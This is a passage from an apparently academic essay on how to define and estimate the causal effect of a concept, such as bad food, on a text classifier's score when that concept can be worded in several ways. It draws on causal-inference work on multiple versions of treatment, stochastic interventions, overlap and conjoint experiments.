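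Edits that lengthen a text are harder to classify. A human editor might replace "Excellent lobster" with two sentences about how cold and tough it was. It seems natural to treat the added length as wording, since length isn't a property of a restaurant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They count length and style among the features that can affect an answer's reward, so someone explaining a reward model would want to hold length fixed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that the effects of perfectly correlated features can't be separated, and that work-related topics, for example, tend to come with a formal tone. A researcher who can edit texts can solve this by writing the missing combination, which here is a short complaint or praise as long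 as the complaint.

Some attributes that accompany a concept should stay part of the concept change. Fong and Grimmer regard the tone of a negative advertisement as part of what makes it negative, because the tone results from the kind of advertisement it is. Lin and colleagues estimate the joint effect of optimism and positive emotion (the "natural" effect, as opposed to the "isolated" one) because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and may be hard to interpret without it. Food poisoning is a comparable case, since no review can praise the food and also report that it made the diner ill. When an attribute occurs only with the treatment, Fong and Grimmer suggest either measuring it and adjusting for it or including it in the treatment's definition.

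### Edits whose consequences spread

Concepts can also affect each other. A diner who got terrible lobster might have been less patient with the waiter and written "appalling waiter" instead of "rude waiter". Suppose $f$ gives 0.20 to the review with only the lobster changed, as before, and 0.12 to the review with both changes. The direct effect of bad food, with the other concepts held fixed, is −0.40. The total effect, which includes the changes bad food causes in the rest of the review, is −0.48.

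Both answers are legitimate, but they call for different sets of texts. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), which groups the pixels of an image into a few high-level variables, requires an intervention on one causal variable to preserve the state of the others. Applied to reviews, that rule would reject "appalling waiter". *Lost in Aggregation* presents the same choice for the components of an aggregate, which an intervention can either fix and cut off from their usual causes or leave subject to those causes. The definition of ICaCE keeps the diner's evening the same but doesn't specify whether bad food may worsen the diner's view of the waiter, so the membership rule has to. If half the editors allow this and half don't, the results will differ between realizations because the editors interpreted the question differently.

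### Holding too much fixed

An edit can't change a concept while holding everything else in the text fixed if "everything else" includes the words that express the concept. Fong and Grimmer make this objection to Pryzant and colleagues' adjustment for the text, arguing that a given text either has the feature or lacks it, so the same text can't supply both sides of a comparison. The lobster review has a small version of the problem. In "Excellent lobster and decor", one word praises both the food and the decor, so no editor can turn the praise for the food into criticism without changing that phrase.

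*The Confounder Trap* examines what happens when researchers who can't edit and rerun texts make this mistake. In its causal diagram, a document's label $D$ generates the words. The reader perceives the treatment $T$ and other attributes $Z$ from the words, and both affect the outcome $Y$. The paper's no-hidden-versions assumption is that if $T=t$, then $Y=Y(t)$, where $Y(t)$ is shorthand for $Y(t,Z)$.

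The paper also assumes that the label matches what the reader perceives ($D=T$). It calls this assumption natural when specific words define the treatment, since readers can be expected to recognise "loved" or "hated". Even then, the effect of the label and the effect of the perceived treatment are different quantities, because documents with different labels may also differ in $Z$.

Estimating the effect with $Z$ held fixed requires overlap, meaning that positive and negative texts both occur among texts that are otherwise alike. A numerical summary of the full text usually encodes "loved" and "hated", so it predicts the treatment almost perfectly, and no positive text has a comparable negative one. The proposed remedy is to delete or mask the words that define the treatment before computing the summary.

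In 1,000 simulations with artificial documents, an average of 99.98% of documents had an estimated probability of treatment below 0.1 or above 0.9 without masking, compared with 1.7% with masking. Masking also reduced the error of all three kinds of estimate. On real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, masking had the lowest error in three of four settings and was close to the lowest in the fourth. The last test examined whether hedging words affect the chance of a timely response, using 8,000 real complaints to a US consumer agency. The raw difference was −3.3 percentage points. With masking, it was −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3.

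These results support masking as a way to restore overlap, but they don't test whether the labels match what readers perceive. In the simulations, the word lists determined both the label and the treatment that produced the outcome, so the two agreed by construction. A word list would still code the sarcastic lobster review as praise.

### Membership decided by the scores

If researchers can freely choose the membership rule, they can always make irrelevance hold. They could exclude the sarcastic wording as unnatural, the severe one as extreme and the mild one as too weak, until all the remaining realizations had the same effect. Irrelevance would then be true by definition, and finding it would be uninformative.

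A line of research called causal feature learning builds classes in this way on purpose. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) puts two detailed states, such as two patterns of neural activity, in one class if they have the same causal effect. Setting the high-level variable to a value then means producing any state in the matching class, a definition that *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) also uses. It is a reasonable method for finding out which distinctions matter to an outcome. For a classifier, though, the grouping becomes

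$$x_1 \sim x_2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad f(x_1) = f(x_2)$$

The review with "Terrible lobster" would share a class with every other text that scores 0.20, possibly including one that praises the lobster and criticizes everything else. Moving from the 0.60 class to the 0.20 class changes the score by −0.40 for every review, but only because the classes are defined by score, so the change gives no information about food.

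The researcher can avoid this circularity by deciding membership without looking at $f$. Annotators could read the original and the candidate, without seeing any scores, and judge what each text conveys about food, decor and service. The researcher would set the required level of agreement, say four annotators out of five, before running the model. Irrelevance could then turn out to be false, because if the annotators accept the sarcastic complaint, it stays in the set whatever its score.

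Researchers can still learn from the scores. Yang and colleagues list three accepted responses to multiple versions: refining the intervention until irrelevance holds, showing that the effect is stable across versions, and finding conditions for a meaningful average. After seeing the +0.10, a researcher might refine the intervention by separating literal complaints from sarcastic ones. That is fine if annotators can apply the distinction to new reviews without seeing the scores, because the scores for literal complaints could still differ from each other in those reviews. Egami and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for codebooks that analysts develop from their data: use some of the documents to find the categories and the rest to estimate the effects. Otherwise analysts may mistake noise for an effect. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* searches for the feature with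 the largest effect, which suits an instructor who wants more students. A researcher asking about food quality has already chosen the feature, and can't redefine it based on the size of the effect.

Annotators make mistakes, and how much these distort the estimated effect depends on the model. Pryzant and colleagues show that if the true effect has the same sign in every text, using labels that are better than chance and adjusting for the rest of the text, mislabelling does no more than shrink the estimate toward zero. If 10% of the texts labelled "bad food" and 10% of those labelled "good food" were wrong, a constant effect of −0.40 would be estimated as −0.32. The lobster example doesn't meet the same-sign condition, because sarcasm raises the score while the other complaints lower it.

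Using a language model as the annotator is cheaper, but it can make the selection of texts circular again. If the annotator is the explained model $f$ itself, or a similar model that misses the same sarcasm, it will reject the sarcastic complaints that $f$ misclassifies, and the effects measured on the remaining realizations will agree more than they should.

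## The concept effect as an average over a distribution of realizations

Once annotators have accepted all four complaints about the lobster as ways of saying that the food was bad, a researcher has four scores instead of a single effect. The researcher can combine them in a weighted average, using the realization distribution, $q$, for the weights. For a given starting review, $q$ specifies the probability of drawing each realization of a concept value.

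The concept effect then has a definition that works even when wording matters. For each starting review $X$, draw one realization $X_1$ of the new concept value from $q_1$ and one realization $X_0$ of the old value from $q_0$. Score both texts, subtract the old score from the new one, and average the differences over draws and over starting reviews:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(q_0 \to q_1) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{X_1 \sim q_1(\cdot \mid X)}[f(X_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{X_0 \sim q_0(\cdot \mid X)}[f(X_0)]\,\Big]$$

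Leaving out the outer average gives the effect for one review. Suppose $q_1$ gives each of the four complaints a probability of 1/4, and $q_0$ always returns the original lobster review. The average score with bad food is $(0.20+0.45+0.05+0.70)/4 = 0.35$, so the effect is $0.35 - 0.60 = -0.25$. This is the average effect of complaints drawn from $q_1$, and none of the four has that effect individually.

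The old value needs a distribution because it has versions too. In the breastfeeding study that Goetghebeur and colleagues discuss, one possible treatment is breastfeeding for three months, and the alternative covers everything from no breastfeeding to almost three months. Similarly, the diner could have praised the lobster in other words. Someone explaining this review's score will want $q_0$ to return the original text. Someone comparing praise with complaints in general will want to spread $q_0$ over several ways of praising the food.

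The average difference is the same whether one person writes both texts in a pair or two strangers do, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Pairing only affects how much the individual differences vary.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure a stochastic intervention. *Incremental causal effects* (2021), a survey of the subject, defines it as assigning treatment at random from a distribution $Q(a \mid x)$, which may depend on the characteristics $x$ of the person treated. The average outcome under $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}(Y^Q)$, and an effect is usually a contrast between two such averages. For reviews, the distribution has to depend on $x$, since "Terrible lobster" isn't a rewrite of a review about soup. Every review is changed to say the food is bad, and only how it says so is random.

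*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* points out that a stochastic intervention changes which potential outcomes enter the average and how often, but not the outcomes themselves. For example, "Terrible lobster" scores 0.20 under every $q$. Choosing $q$ is therefore part of deciding which effect to measure, and testing $f$ cannot show which $q$ is right.

### One fixed edit, and the case where wording is irrelevant

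The usual practice of scoring one edited text per review is a special case. If $e(x)$ is the edited version of $x$, let $q_1$ put all its weight on $e(x)$ and let $q_0$ put all its weight on $x$. Both inner averages then contain a single text, and the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[f(e(X)) - f(X)\big]$$

A researcher who makes one edit per review has therefore chosen a realization distribution, though probably without thinking of it that way.

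If treatment-variation irrelevance holds, the choice is harmless. Every realization of the new value then has the same score for a given review, say $s_1(x)$, and every realization of the old value has the score $s_0(x)$. Since the probabilities in $q_1$ add up to 1,

$$\sum_{x_1} q_1(x_1 \mid x)\, f(x_1) = s_1(x) \sum_{x_1} q_1(x_1 \mid x) = s_1(x)$$

The same step works for $q_0$, so every pair of distributions gives the effect $s_1(x) - s_0(x)$. The converse holds as well. If every $q_1$ gives the same number for a review, then so do the distributions that put all their weight on one text, which means that all the texts have the same score. Irrelevance is thus exactly the condition under which nobody needs to mention $q$. (This assumes that $q$ only draws texts that satisfy the membership rule. A distribution that sometimes returned complaints about the waiter could give a different answer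 even under irrelevance.)

### The average already inside ICaCE

The first term of ICaCE, as Abraham and colleagues define it, is already an average over such a distribution. In the notation used here, with $u$ again standing for the diner's evening,

$$q_1(x' \mid x) = \Pr\nolimits_g\big(x' \mid do(C=c'),\, U=u\big), \qquad q_0 \text{ always returns } x$$

The causal graph in *CEBaB* has a second outside variable, $V$, next to $U$, and the definition doesn't hold $V$ fixed. $V$ could include the diner's choice of words, for instance. If the evening determined every word of the review, the distribution would contain only one text and the expectation would be unnecessary.

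The empirical version replaces the expectation with one edited text. If that text were a random draw from $q_1$, the estimate would be right on average but could be far off for any one review. This matters for how Abraham and colleagues grade explanation methods, because they measure the distance between a method's estimate and the score difference for one edited pair. They call the average distance the ICaCE-Error.

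Suppose a method correctly reports an average effect of −0.25 for the lobster review, with equal weights on the four complaints. If the benchmark contains only one of them, the method's absolute error is 0.15 for the blunt complaint, 0.10 for the mild one, 0.30 for the severe one and 0.35 for the sarcastic one, so its expected error is 0.225. Part of a method's measured error can therefore come from the benchmark having only one edit. Estimates of CaCE are less affected because the random differences between single edits and their averages tend to cancel over many reviews.

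### Each reviewer's own wording

One natural choice of $q$ gives every reviewer the complaint that this reviewer would have written, just as each patient can have the surgeon whom the hospital would have assigned, $K(1)$. VanderWeele and Hernán call the resulting average effect, compared with nobody having surgery, the overall treatment effect. Their Theorem 3 gives a way to estimate this effect without knowing who operated on whom:

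$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,K(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,K(0))] = \sum_{l,w} \big\{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1,l,w] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}0,l,w]\big\} \Pr(l,w)$$

To compute the right-hand side, we sort the patients into groups that share the same values of $l$ and $w$. Within each group, we subtract the average outcome of the untreated patients from the average outcome of the treated patients. We then average these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. This gives the overall effect if the treated and untreated patients within each group are comparable.

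The covariates $L$ are the usual confounders, such as how ill a patient was initially. $W$ contains variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment and its version. VanderWeele and Hernán's example is a patient's health plan, which might influence both whether the patient has surgery and which surgeon performs it. The theorem requires adjusting for the health plan, which would be easy to leave out because it doesn't directly affect the outcome.

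In reviews, the reviewer's mood can have the same role. Suppose a collection of reviews differ only in what they express about the food. Half of the reviewers are irritable and half are calm, and the irritable ones complain about the food more often and in harsher words. All the figures are invented, and the scores for the mild and severe wordings are the same as in the lobster review.

| | Calm reviewers | Irritable reviewers |
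|---|---|---|
| Share who complain about the food | 20% | 60% |
| Complaints with the severe wording (score 0.05) | 20% | 80% |
| Complaints with the mild wording (score 0.45) | 80% | 20% |
| Average score of a complaint | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Score when the food was good | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The effect of bad food is $0.37 - 0.60 = -0.23$ for calm reviewers and $0.13 - 0.60 = -0.47$ for irritable ones. The two groups are the same size, so the overall effect is −0.35. But irritable reviewers wrote three quarters of the actual complaints, so those complaints have an average score of 0.19. Comparing average scores without adjusting for mood gives −0.41.

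The difference arises even though mood affects the classifier's output only through the words. If everyone complained, half of the complaints would have the severe wording, whereas 65% of the actual complaints do. In VanderWeele and Hernán's own example, the difference goes in the other direction. The health plan that sends more of its members to surgery also sends more of them to the less effective surgeon, and the unadjusted comparison gives 0.271 instead of the true 0.286.

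The figure of −0.41 is still the effect of bad food among the reviewers who actually complained, because it averages over the words they used, and their reviews would have scored 0.60 with good food. VanderWeele and Hernán's Theorem 2 covers this effect of treatment on the treated. Estimating it doesn't require data on $W$ when the untreated condition has only one version, as it does here.

That no longer works if mood also affects the rest of the review. Suppose irritable reviewers are also harsher about the waiter, which lowers their scores by 0.10 whatever the food was like. This separate effect on the score makes mood an ordinary confounder. The unadjusted comparison then gives about −0.45, although the effect of bad food is still −0.35 overall and −0.41 among those who complained.

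### Wording borrowed from other reviewers

One can assign versions from a distribution chosen in advance instead of predicting which version each person would have received. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with work by Taubman and colleagues (2008), who asked how much coronary heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Both thirty and ninety minutes would satisfy that instruction, so Taubman and colleagues considered two ways of specifying the duration.

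In a threshold intervention, people who already exercise for at least 30 minutes keep their usual amount, and everyone else exercises for exactly 30. A representative intervention also leaves the first group unchanged, but it assigns each of the others an amount drawn at random from the amounts exercised by people with the same covariates who exercise for at least 30 minutes. Someone who now exercises for 10 minutes would get 30 under the threshold intervention, but might get 30, 45 or 90 under the representative one.

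Young, Logan and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Probability Weighted Estimation of Risk Under Representative Interventions in Observational Studies*, extend representative interventions to treatments that people have to keep within a range over time. They classify these interventions as random dynamic interventions, which correspond to a $q$ that depends on the person.

For the lobster review, a threshold intervention would use the mildest wording that annotators still accept as a complaint. If that is "The lobster was a letdown", the effect is −0.15. A threshold intervention only makes sense when the differences can be ordered by dose, like minutes of exercise. Most differences in wording can't be ordered this way. For example, it is hard to say whether sarcasm is more or less of a complaint than bluntness. A representative intervention needs no order, since it draws a complaint from comparable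 reviews that contain one.

Abraham and colleagues include a similar baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review, it finds another diner's original review with the required food label and the same labels for decor, service and noise, and scores that review instead of an edited one. A classifier predicts the labels. Averaged over many draws, the baseline estimates a representative intervention on the whole review, with the labels as covariates. The other diner's review also differs in restaurant, dishes and possibly mood, all of which can affect the score.

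VanderWeele and Hernán's Theorem 5 states what the representative intervention does to the people who weren't treated. Let $G$ be a version drawn from treated people with the same $l$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,G) \mid A{=}0] = \sum_{l,k} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1,k,l]\,\Pr(k \mid A{=}1,l)\,\Pr(l \mid A{=}0)$$

The first factor is the average outcome for each version, the second is how common the version is among similar treated people, and the third is how common each kind of person is among the untreated. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that the result needn't equal what would have happened if the untreated people had received the treatment, because they might have received different versions.

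Theorem 6 covers that other quantity. Its formula adds $w$ to the covariates in all three factors, so untreated people get versions from treated people who also share their $W$. The theorem also assumes that, among people with the same $l$ and $w$, the version someone would receive under treatment is unrelated to whether they were treated.

In the invented example, one third of the reviewers who praised the food are irritable. If they borrow their wording from the actual complaints regardless of mood, as in Theorem 5 with no covariates, 65% of them get the severe wording and the effect is −0.41. If they borrow only from reviewers in the same mood, as in Theorem 6, 40% get the severe wording and the effect is −0.31. Only the −0.31 estimates what these reviewers' own complaints would have done. It is also consistent with the overall effect, which averages −0.41 for the 40% of reviewers who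 complained and −0.31 for the 60% who didn't: $0.4 \times (-0.41) + 0.6 \times (-0.31) = -0.35$.

Researchers can also deliberately draw versions from a different group. VanderWeele and Hernán suggest this for studying racial disparities in health care. Black and white patients might receive different versions of the same treatment, for example if hospitals monitor white patients on ventilators more carefully. Researchers can then ask how much better the black patients would have done with versions drawn from comparable white patients. The same idea could apply to a classifier that penalises complaints by non-native speakers more heavily than those by native speakers. Giving the non-native speakers' reviews the native speakers' wordings would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

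### Concept first or text first

These results assume that treatment comes before version, as when a doctor recommends surgery and the hospital then assigns a surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernán also consider the opposite order, in which a researcher defines the treatment afterwards by grouping the values of a finer variable. They think exercise could fit either order. The number of minutes might be the basic variable, with "at least 30" added by the researcher, or a person might first decide to do at least 30 and then decide how many more. For loneliness, they think the versions more clearly come first, because many different events and decisions can make people lonely and it is difficult to think of these as coming after the loneliness.

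Theorem 8 deals with treatments made by grouping. Let $K$ be the finer variable, and let $A=1$ if $K$ falls in one set of values and $A=0$ if it falls in the rest. If $L$ removes any confounding between $K$ and the outcome, then

$$\sum_{l} \big\{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1,l] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}0,l]\big\}\Pr(l) = \sum_{l,k} \mathbb{E}[Y(k) \mid l]\,\big\{\Pr(k \mid A{=}1,l) - \Pr(k \mid A{=}0,l)\big\}\Pr(l)$$

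The left-hand side is the usual adjusted comparison. The right-hand side sums over versions as well as covariates, and it describes a randomized trial in which one arm receives versions of $A=1$ in the proportions found among similar people, and the other arm receives versions of $A=0$ in the same way.

Both orders occur with texts. In the graph behind ICaCE, the diner's evening affects the concepts, which affect the text. *The Confounder Trap* likewise simulates a document by choosing its label first, then its mix of topics and finally its words. But Egami and colleagues use their codebook to determine the treatment from a finished text. A single dataset can contain both orders. Abraham and colleagues gave crowdworkers an edit goal, such as making the text negative about the food, and five crowdworkers then labelled each edited text. If the label disagrees with the goal, the researcher has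 to decide which is the treatment.

Under the text-first order, if $K$ is the whole text, a classifier's outcome $Y(k)$ is $f(k)$, regardless of who wrote the text or why. Nothing can confound it, so Theorem 8 applies without any covariates, and even a plain difference between average scores is a causal effect. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues with red and green bars, the difference of 0.21 between average scores is the true effect of replacing a randomly chosen green image with a randomly chosen red one. But red images more often contained a horizontal bar, so the replacement often changed the orientation too.

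The theorem is correct, but it concerns the effect of replacing whole images, which is not what a person asking about colour wants to know. Including the other concepts in $L$ helps, because red and green bars are then compared at the same orientation, which should give approximately the 0.00 that Goyal and colleagues found by recolouring. For reviews, $L$ would include decor, service and anything else the membership rule holds fixed.

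The concept-first order fits the original question better. When we ask "What if the food had been bad?", we start with a review and change the concept value, but leave the new wording open. An editor following an instruction works in the same order. The text-first order suits existing texts that were labelled after they were written, as long as the result is described as a comparison of two distributions of whole texts.

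### Working from texts that already exist

Researchers sometimes have to rely on existing texts, for example when the outcome comes from people who have already read them, or when a company has shut down a model and kept only its old inputs and scores. Estimating the effect of bad food then requires adjusting for whatever influenced both the complaint and its wording, including things that websites don't record, such as the reviewer's mood.

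Often the only trace of a reviewer's mood is the review itself, so researchers adjust for a numerical summary of the text and risk losing overlap, because the summary gives away the concept too. *The Confounder Trap* includes a bound on how bad this gets. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve when predicting the concept value from the summary. For any margin $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2,

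$$\text{share of texts whose probability of treatment lies between } \alpha \text{ and } 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

This is because, if a text's probability of treatment lies in that range, even the best guess about its concept value is wrong with a probability of at least $\alpha$. Many such texts would therefore raise the error rate. If a predictor errs on only 1% of new texts, then $R$ is at most 0.01, and at most 10% of the texts can have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The remaining texts, at least 90%, have few or no comparable texts with the opposite concept value.

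A less informative summary isn't necessarily better, since it may also miss the mood. The ideal summary would predict the concept exactly as well as the true confounders do, but nobody knows how well that is because the true confounders haven't been measured.

Some failures of overlap are unrelated to the summary. Goetghebeur and colleagues give the example of mothers who can't breastfeed for medical reasons, for whom the effect of breastfeeding may be impossible to estimate and is irrelevant anyway. A review of a bar that serves no food is similar, and the researcher should probably leave it out.

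Averaging over wordings makes overlap easier to achieve. If calm reviewers never write that the lobster made them ill, we can't estimate the effect of that wording on their reviews from existing texts. For the overall effect in Theorem 3, however, overlap only requires that some calm reviewers complain and others don't, because that effect averages over the wordings calm reviewers do use.

*Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) recommends a similar change of target for the deconfounder, a method that estimates a stand-in for unmeasured confounders from the treatments. Fixing the treatments limits which values the stand-in can take, so overlap fails for much the same reason as with text summaries. The paper proposes comparing two distributions of treatments instead of two fixed sets of values. An incremental intervention, the main subject of *Incremental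 causal effects*, goes further and only shifts each person's probability of treatment. This doesn't require overlap, but it measures a different effect, that of making complaints about food somewhat more or less common.

### What newly written texts make easier

Most of these difficulties disappear when the researcher can edit reviews and run $f$ on the results. The researcher asks for a bad-food version of every starting review, whoever wrote it, so a reviewer's mood can't influence which reviews receive the treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán note that treatment and version have no common causes when treatment is randomized, and that all of their conditions about confounding hold if the version is randomized too. A researcher who draws wordings from a written list with a random number generator has randomized both. Each starting review also gets a score for each concept value, so the researcher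 doesn't have to find a comparable review.

In the invented example, the researcher could give each review the severe wording with probability 1/2 and the mild wording otherwise. The average effect would be −0.35, without measuring mood, but it would match the overall effect only because the researcher happened to pick the right proportion. Hired editors don't share the reviewers' moods, so they may use the severe wording at a different rate. If they used it 80% of the time, the experiment would give −0.47, which is a correct causal effect for the editors' distribution but a poor estimate of the effect for the reviewers' distribution. Writing new texts removes the confounding, but the result still depends on the choice of $q$.

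New texts can also differ in more than the concept. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* uses a language model to write texts in which a target feature is stronger or weaker, but recognizes that the two versions may also differ in topic and tone, so some adjustment may still be needed. With edited reviews, annotators can reject an edit that also changes what the review says about the decor, but they may overlook a small shift in tone that affects $f$.

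### Interventions that nobody could carry out

A critic might object that an average over versions often describes an experiment that nobody could perform. VanderWeele and Hernán raise this problem about their own example, which uses data on 229 older adults in Chicago. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, they counted anyone above the median of 35 as lonely. After adjusting for earlier loneliness, earlier depressive symptoms and other characteristics, they found that the lonely group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% interval 0.03 to 4.85).

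By Theorem 8, this estimates the result of a trial in which each person in one arm gets a loneliness score drawn at random from similar people above 35, and each person in the other arm gets one drawn from similar people at or below 35. VanderWeele and Hernán caution that this interpretation requires no unmeasured confounding, which may be unrealistic, and that nobody could realistically run the trial. They add that if researchers don't know the underlying treatment, meaning the events or decisions that made people lonely, they can hardly judge whether they have adjusted for the causes it shares with depression.

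These caveats matter much less for a classifier with a stated $q$, because the underlying treatment is a text and the researcher has the exact text. A randomized trial, which rules out confounding, is impossible for loneliness. A researcher can run one on reviews in an afternoon, since drawing a complaint at random from a list and scoring it takes a fraction of a second.

The objection does apply to ICaCE as Abraham and colleagues define it, because nobody can sample the texts the diner would have written. Researchers can only sample from a substitute, such as what a crowdworker writes after reading the original review. I think it is better to define the effect by the substitute, which others can reproduce, and to argue separately about how closely it matches what the diner would have written.

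Another caveat from VanderWeele and Hernán applies even when the experiment is easy to run. A claim that treatment is better than control on average always depends on how people currently assign versions, and some versions of the control may still be better than some versions of the treatment. With equal weights on the four complaints, bad food lowers the lobster review's score by 0.25 on average, yet the sarcastic complaint scores higher than the original praise. If sarcasm were common enough among the complaints, the average effect would be positive, even though the classifier would be the same.

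## How the choice of distribution changes the answer

The blunt complaint about the lobster lowers the classifier's score by 0.40, the mild one by 0.15 and the severe one by 0.55, while the sarcastic one raises it by 0.10. The average effect of bad food therefore depends on how often people are sarcastic. The table shows this average under four sets of invented weights.

| Realization distribution | Blunt | Mild | Severe | Sarcastic | Average effect |
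|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blunt edit only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reviewers on a restaurant site | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.32 |
| A forum whose members love sarcasm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.025 |

For the restaurant site, the calculation is

$$0.50(-0.40) + 0.30(-0.15) + 0.15(-0.55) + 0.05(0.10) = -0.3225$$

The classifier, the starting review and the list of acceptable complaints are the same in every row, so the change of sign comes from the weights alone.

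Equal weights depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the list into entries. If "Terrible lobster" and "Awful lobster" were separate entries, both with a score of 0.20, equal weights on the five entries would give −0.28 instead of −0.25.

### How far the average can move

An average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged, so with these four complaints, every distribution gives an effect between −0.55 and +0.10. The choice of distribution can therefore change the sign of a concept effect only if some realizations raise the score and others lower it.

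Here the average effect becomes positive only if most complaints are sarcastic. The sarcastic share would have to exceed 60% if every other complaint were mild, or about 78% if the other complaints kept the restaurant site's proportions.

We can also limit how far apart two distributions can put the answer. Let $e_k$ be the effect of realization $k$, and let $q$ and $q'$ be two distributions over the same realizations. The gap between the two average effects is

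$$\sum_k \big[q(k) - q'(k)\big]\, e_k$$

and its size is at most

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,q') \times \big(\max_k e_k - \min_k e_k\big), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(q,q') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q(k) - q'(k)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving probability from one wording to another changes the average effect by at most the amount moved times the range of the effects.

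Moving from equal weights to the restaurant site's weights takes 0.10 from the severe wording and 0.20 from the sarcastic one, and adds 0.25 to the blunt wording and 0.05 to the mild one, so the total variation distance is 0.30. The effects have a range of 0.65, so the bound on the gap is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. The actual gap is only 0.0725, because the effects of the severe and sarcastic wordings are at opposite ends of the range and taking weight from both largely cancels out. Between the restaurant site and the forum, the distance is 0.75, the bound is 0.4875 and the gap is 0.3475. This gap is a much larger fraction of its bound because all the probability that moves goes to the wording with the highest effect.

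The bound is useful to somebody who knows only roughly how customers write. If two plausible guesses about their wording are 0.10 apart in total variation, the choice between them changes the effect by at most 0.065. The range is the less certain part of this calculation, since it comes from four complaints and a fifth might score 0.90. But if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the range can't exceed 1, so the total variation distance alone is a safe bound.

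### Rankings and differences between groups

People often use concept effects to rank concepts. Suppose changing the decor from good to bad lowers the lobster review's score by 0.30, whatever the wording. Food then matters more than decor under the blunt edit and the restaurant site's weights, but less under equal weights and the forum's weights. The ranking can reverse in this way whenever the ranges of the two concepts' effects overlap.

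This could happen with real benchmarks too. In the experiment on BERT's star ratings, the average effect of food was 0.48 stars larger than the average effect of service. If the harshest kind of food edit had an average effect one star larger than the gentlest kind, moving half of the edits from harsh to gentle would reduce the average effect of food by 0.50 stars and put service first.

Differences between groups of people can arise in the same way. Someone who compared the restaurant site (−0.32) with the forum (+0.025) might conclude that the classifier takes complaints from forum members less seriously. But it gives every wording the same score wherever it appears, and the whole difference comes from how often each group uses each wording. For two groups $A$ and $B$, the gap between average effects is

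$$\underbrace{\sum_k \big[q_A(k) - q_B(k)\big]\, e_B(k)}_{\text{different wording}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_A(k)\,\big[e_A(k) - e_B(k)\big]}_{\text{different response to the same wording}}$$

In the lobster example, the second sum is zero. It would be nonzero if, for example, the classifier penalised "Terrible lobster" more heavily in reviews with grammatical errors and one group made more of those errors.

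In their example of racial disparities in health care, VanderWeele and Hernán suggest comparing the effects of two versions of a treatment within each group, to check whether the groups receive different versions because the versions work differently for them. A researcher studying a classifier can put the same two wordings into reviews by both groups and check whether the difference in scores is the same for both groups.

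As they warn, each average effect in these comparisons refers to the current way of assigning versions. They suggest calling a treatment with a specified version a "regime" and a treatment with an unknown rule for assigning versions a "policy". In these terms, −0.40 is the effect of a regime, the blunt edit, while −0.32 is the effect of a policy, bad food as the restaurant site's reviewers word it. They explain that the effect of a policy is useful when nobody can choose the version. The best surgeon can't perform every operation, so a health service choosing between surgery and radiation needs to know how patients fare with the surgeons it has. Similarly, a company that runs a classifier on reviews can't choose its customers' words, so it needs to know the effect of the wording they use.

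### The politicians in conjoint experiments

Political scientists have measured how much the choice of distribution can matter in conjoint experiments. In these experiments, respondents choose between invented profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. Researchers usually report the average effect of one attribute, such as being female, over all combinations of the others. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of them, every attribute had a uniform distribution, with all its levels equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution in the main text.

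Uniform distributions can produce unrealistic candidates. In Ono and Burden's (2019) experiment, 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates who differed in up to 13 attributes. With attributes drawn uniformly, two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. De la Cuesta and colleagues compared this with the 115th US Congress, where they could classify only one of 296 Republicans as pro-choice and two as neutral. They then re-estimated the effect of being female, using weights based on the attributes of actual members of Congress.

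| Distribution of the other attributes | Effect of being female on the chance of being chosen for Congress (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Republican members of Congress | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Democratic members of Congress | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

Ono and Burden used the uniform distribution and found that voters discriminate against women who run for president but not against women who run for Congress. With realistic profiles, Republican women who run for Congress appear to be at a disadvantage and Democratic women at an advantage.

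The intervals in the last two rows understate the uncertainty. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers, treated it as the truth and simulated new experiments from it, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the model. They also reweighted the original answers directly and found the same pattern with much wider intervals. For congressional and presidential candidates together, that analysis gave −2.87 points with Republican profiles (−6.39 to 0.63) and +2.84 with Democratic ones (−0.20 to 5.87), and both intervals include zero.

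Their formula for the gap between the two kinds of average closely resembles the one for wordings. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the effect of being female when the other attributes are $t$, and let $t_0$ be any fixed combination of them. Then

$$\text{gap} = \sum_t \big[\Delta(t) - \Delta(t_0)\big]\big[\Pr\nolimits^{*}(t) - \Pr\nolimits^{U}(t)\big]$$

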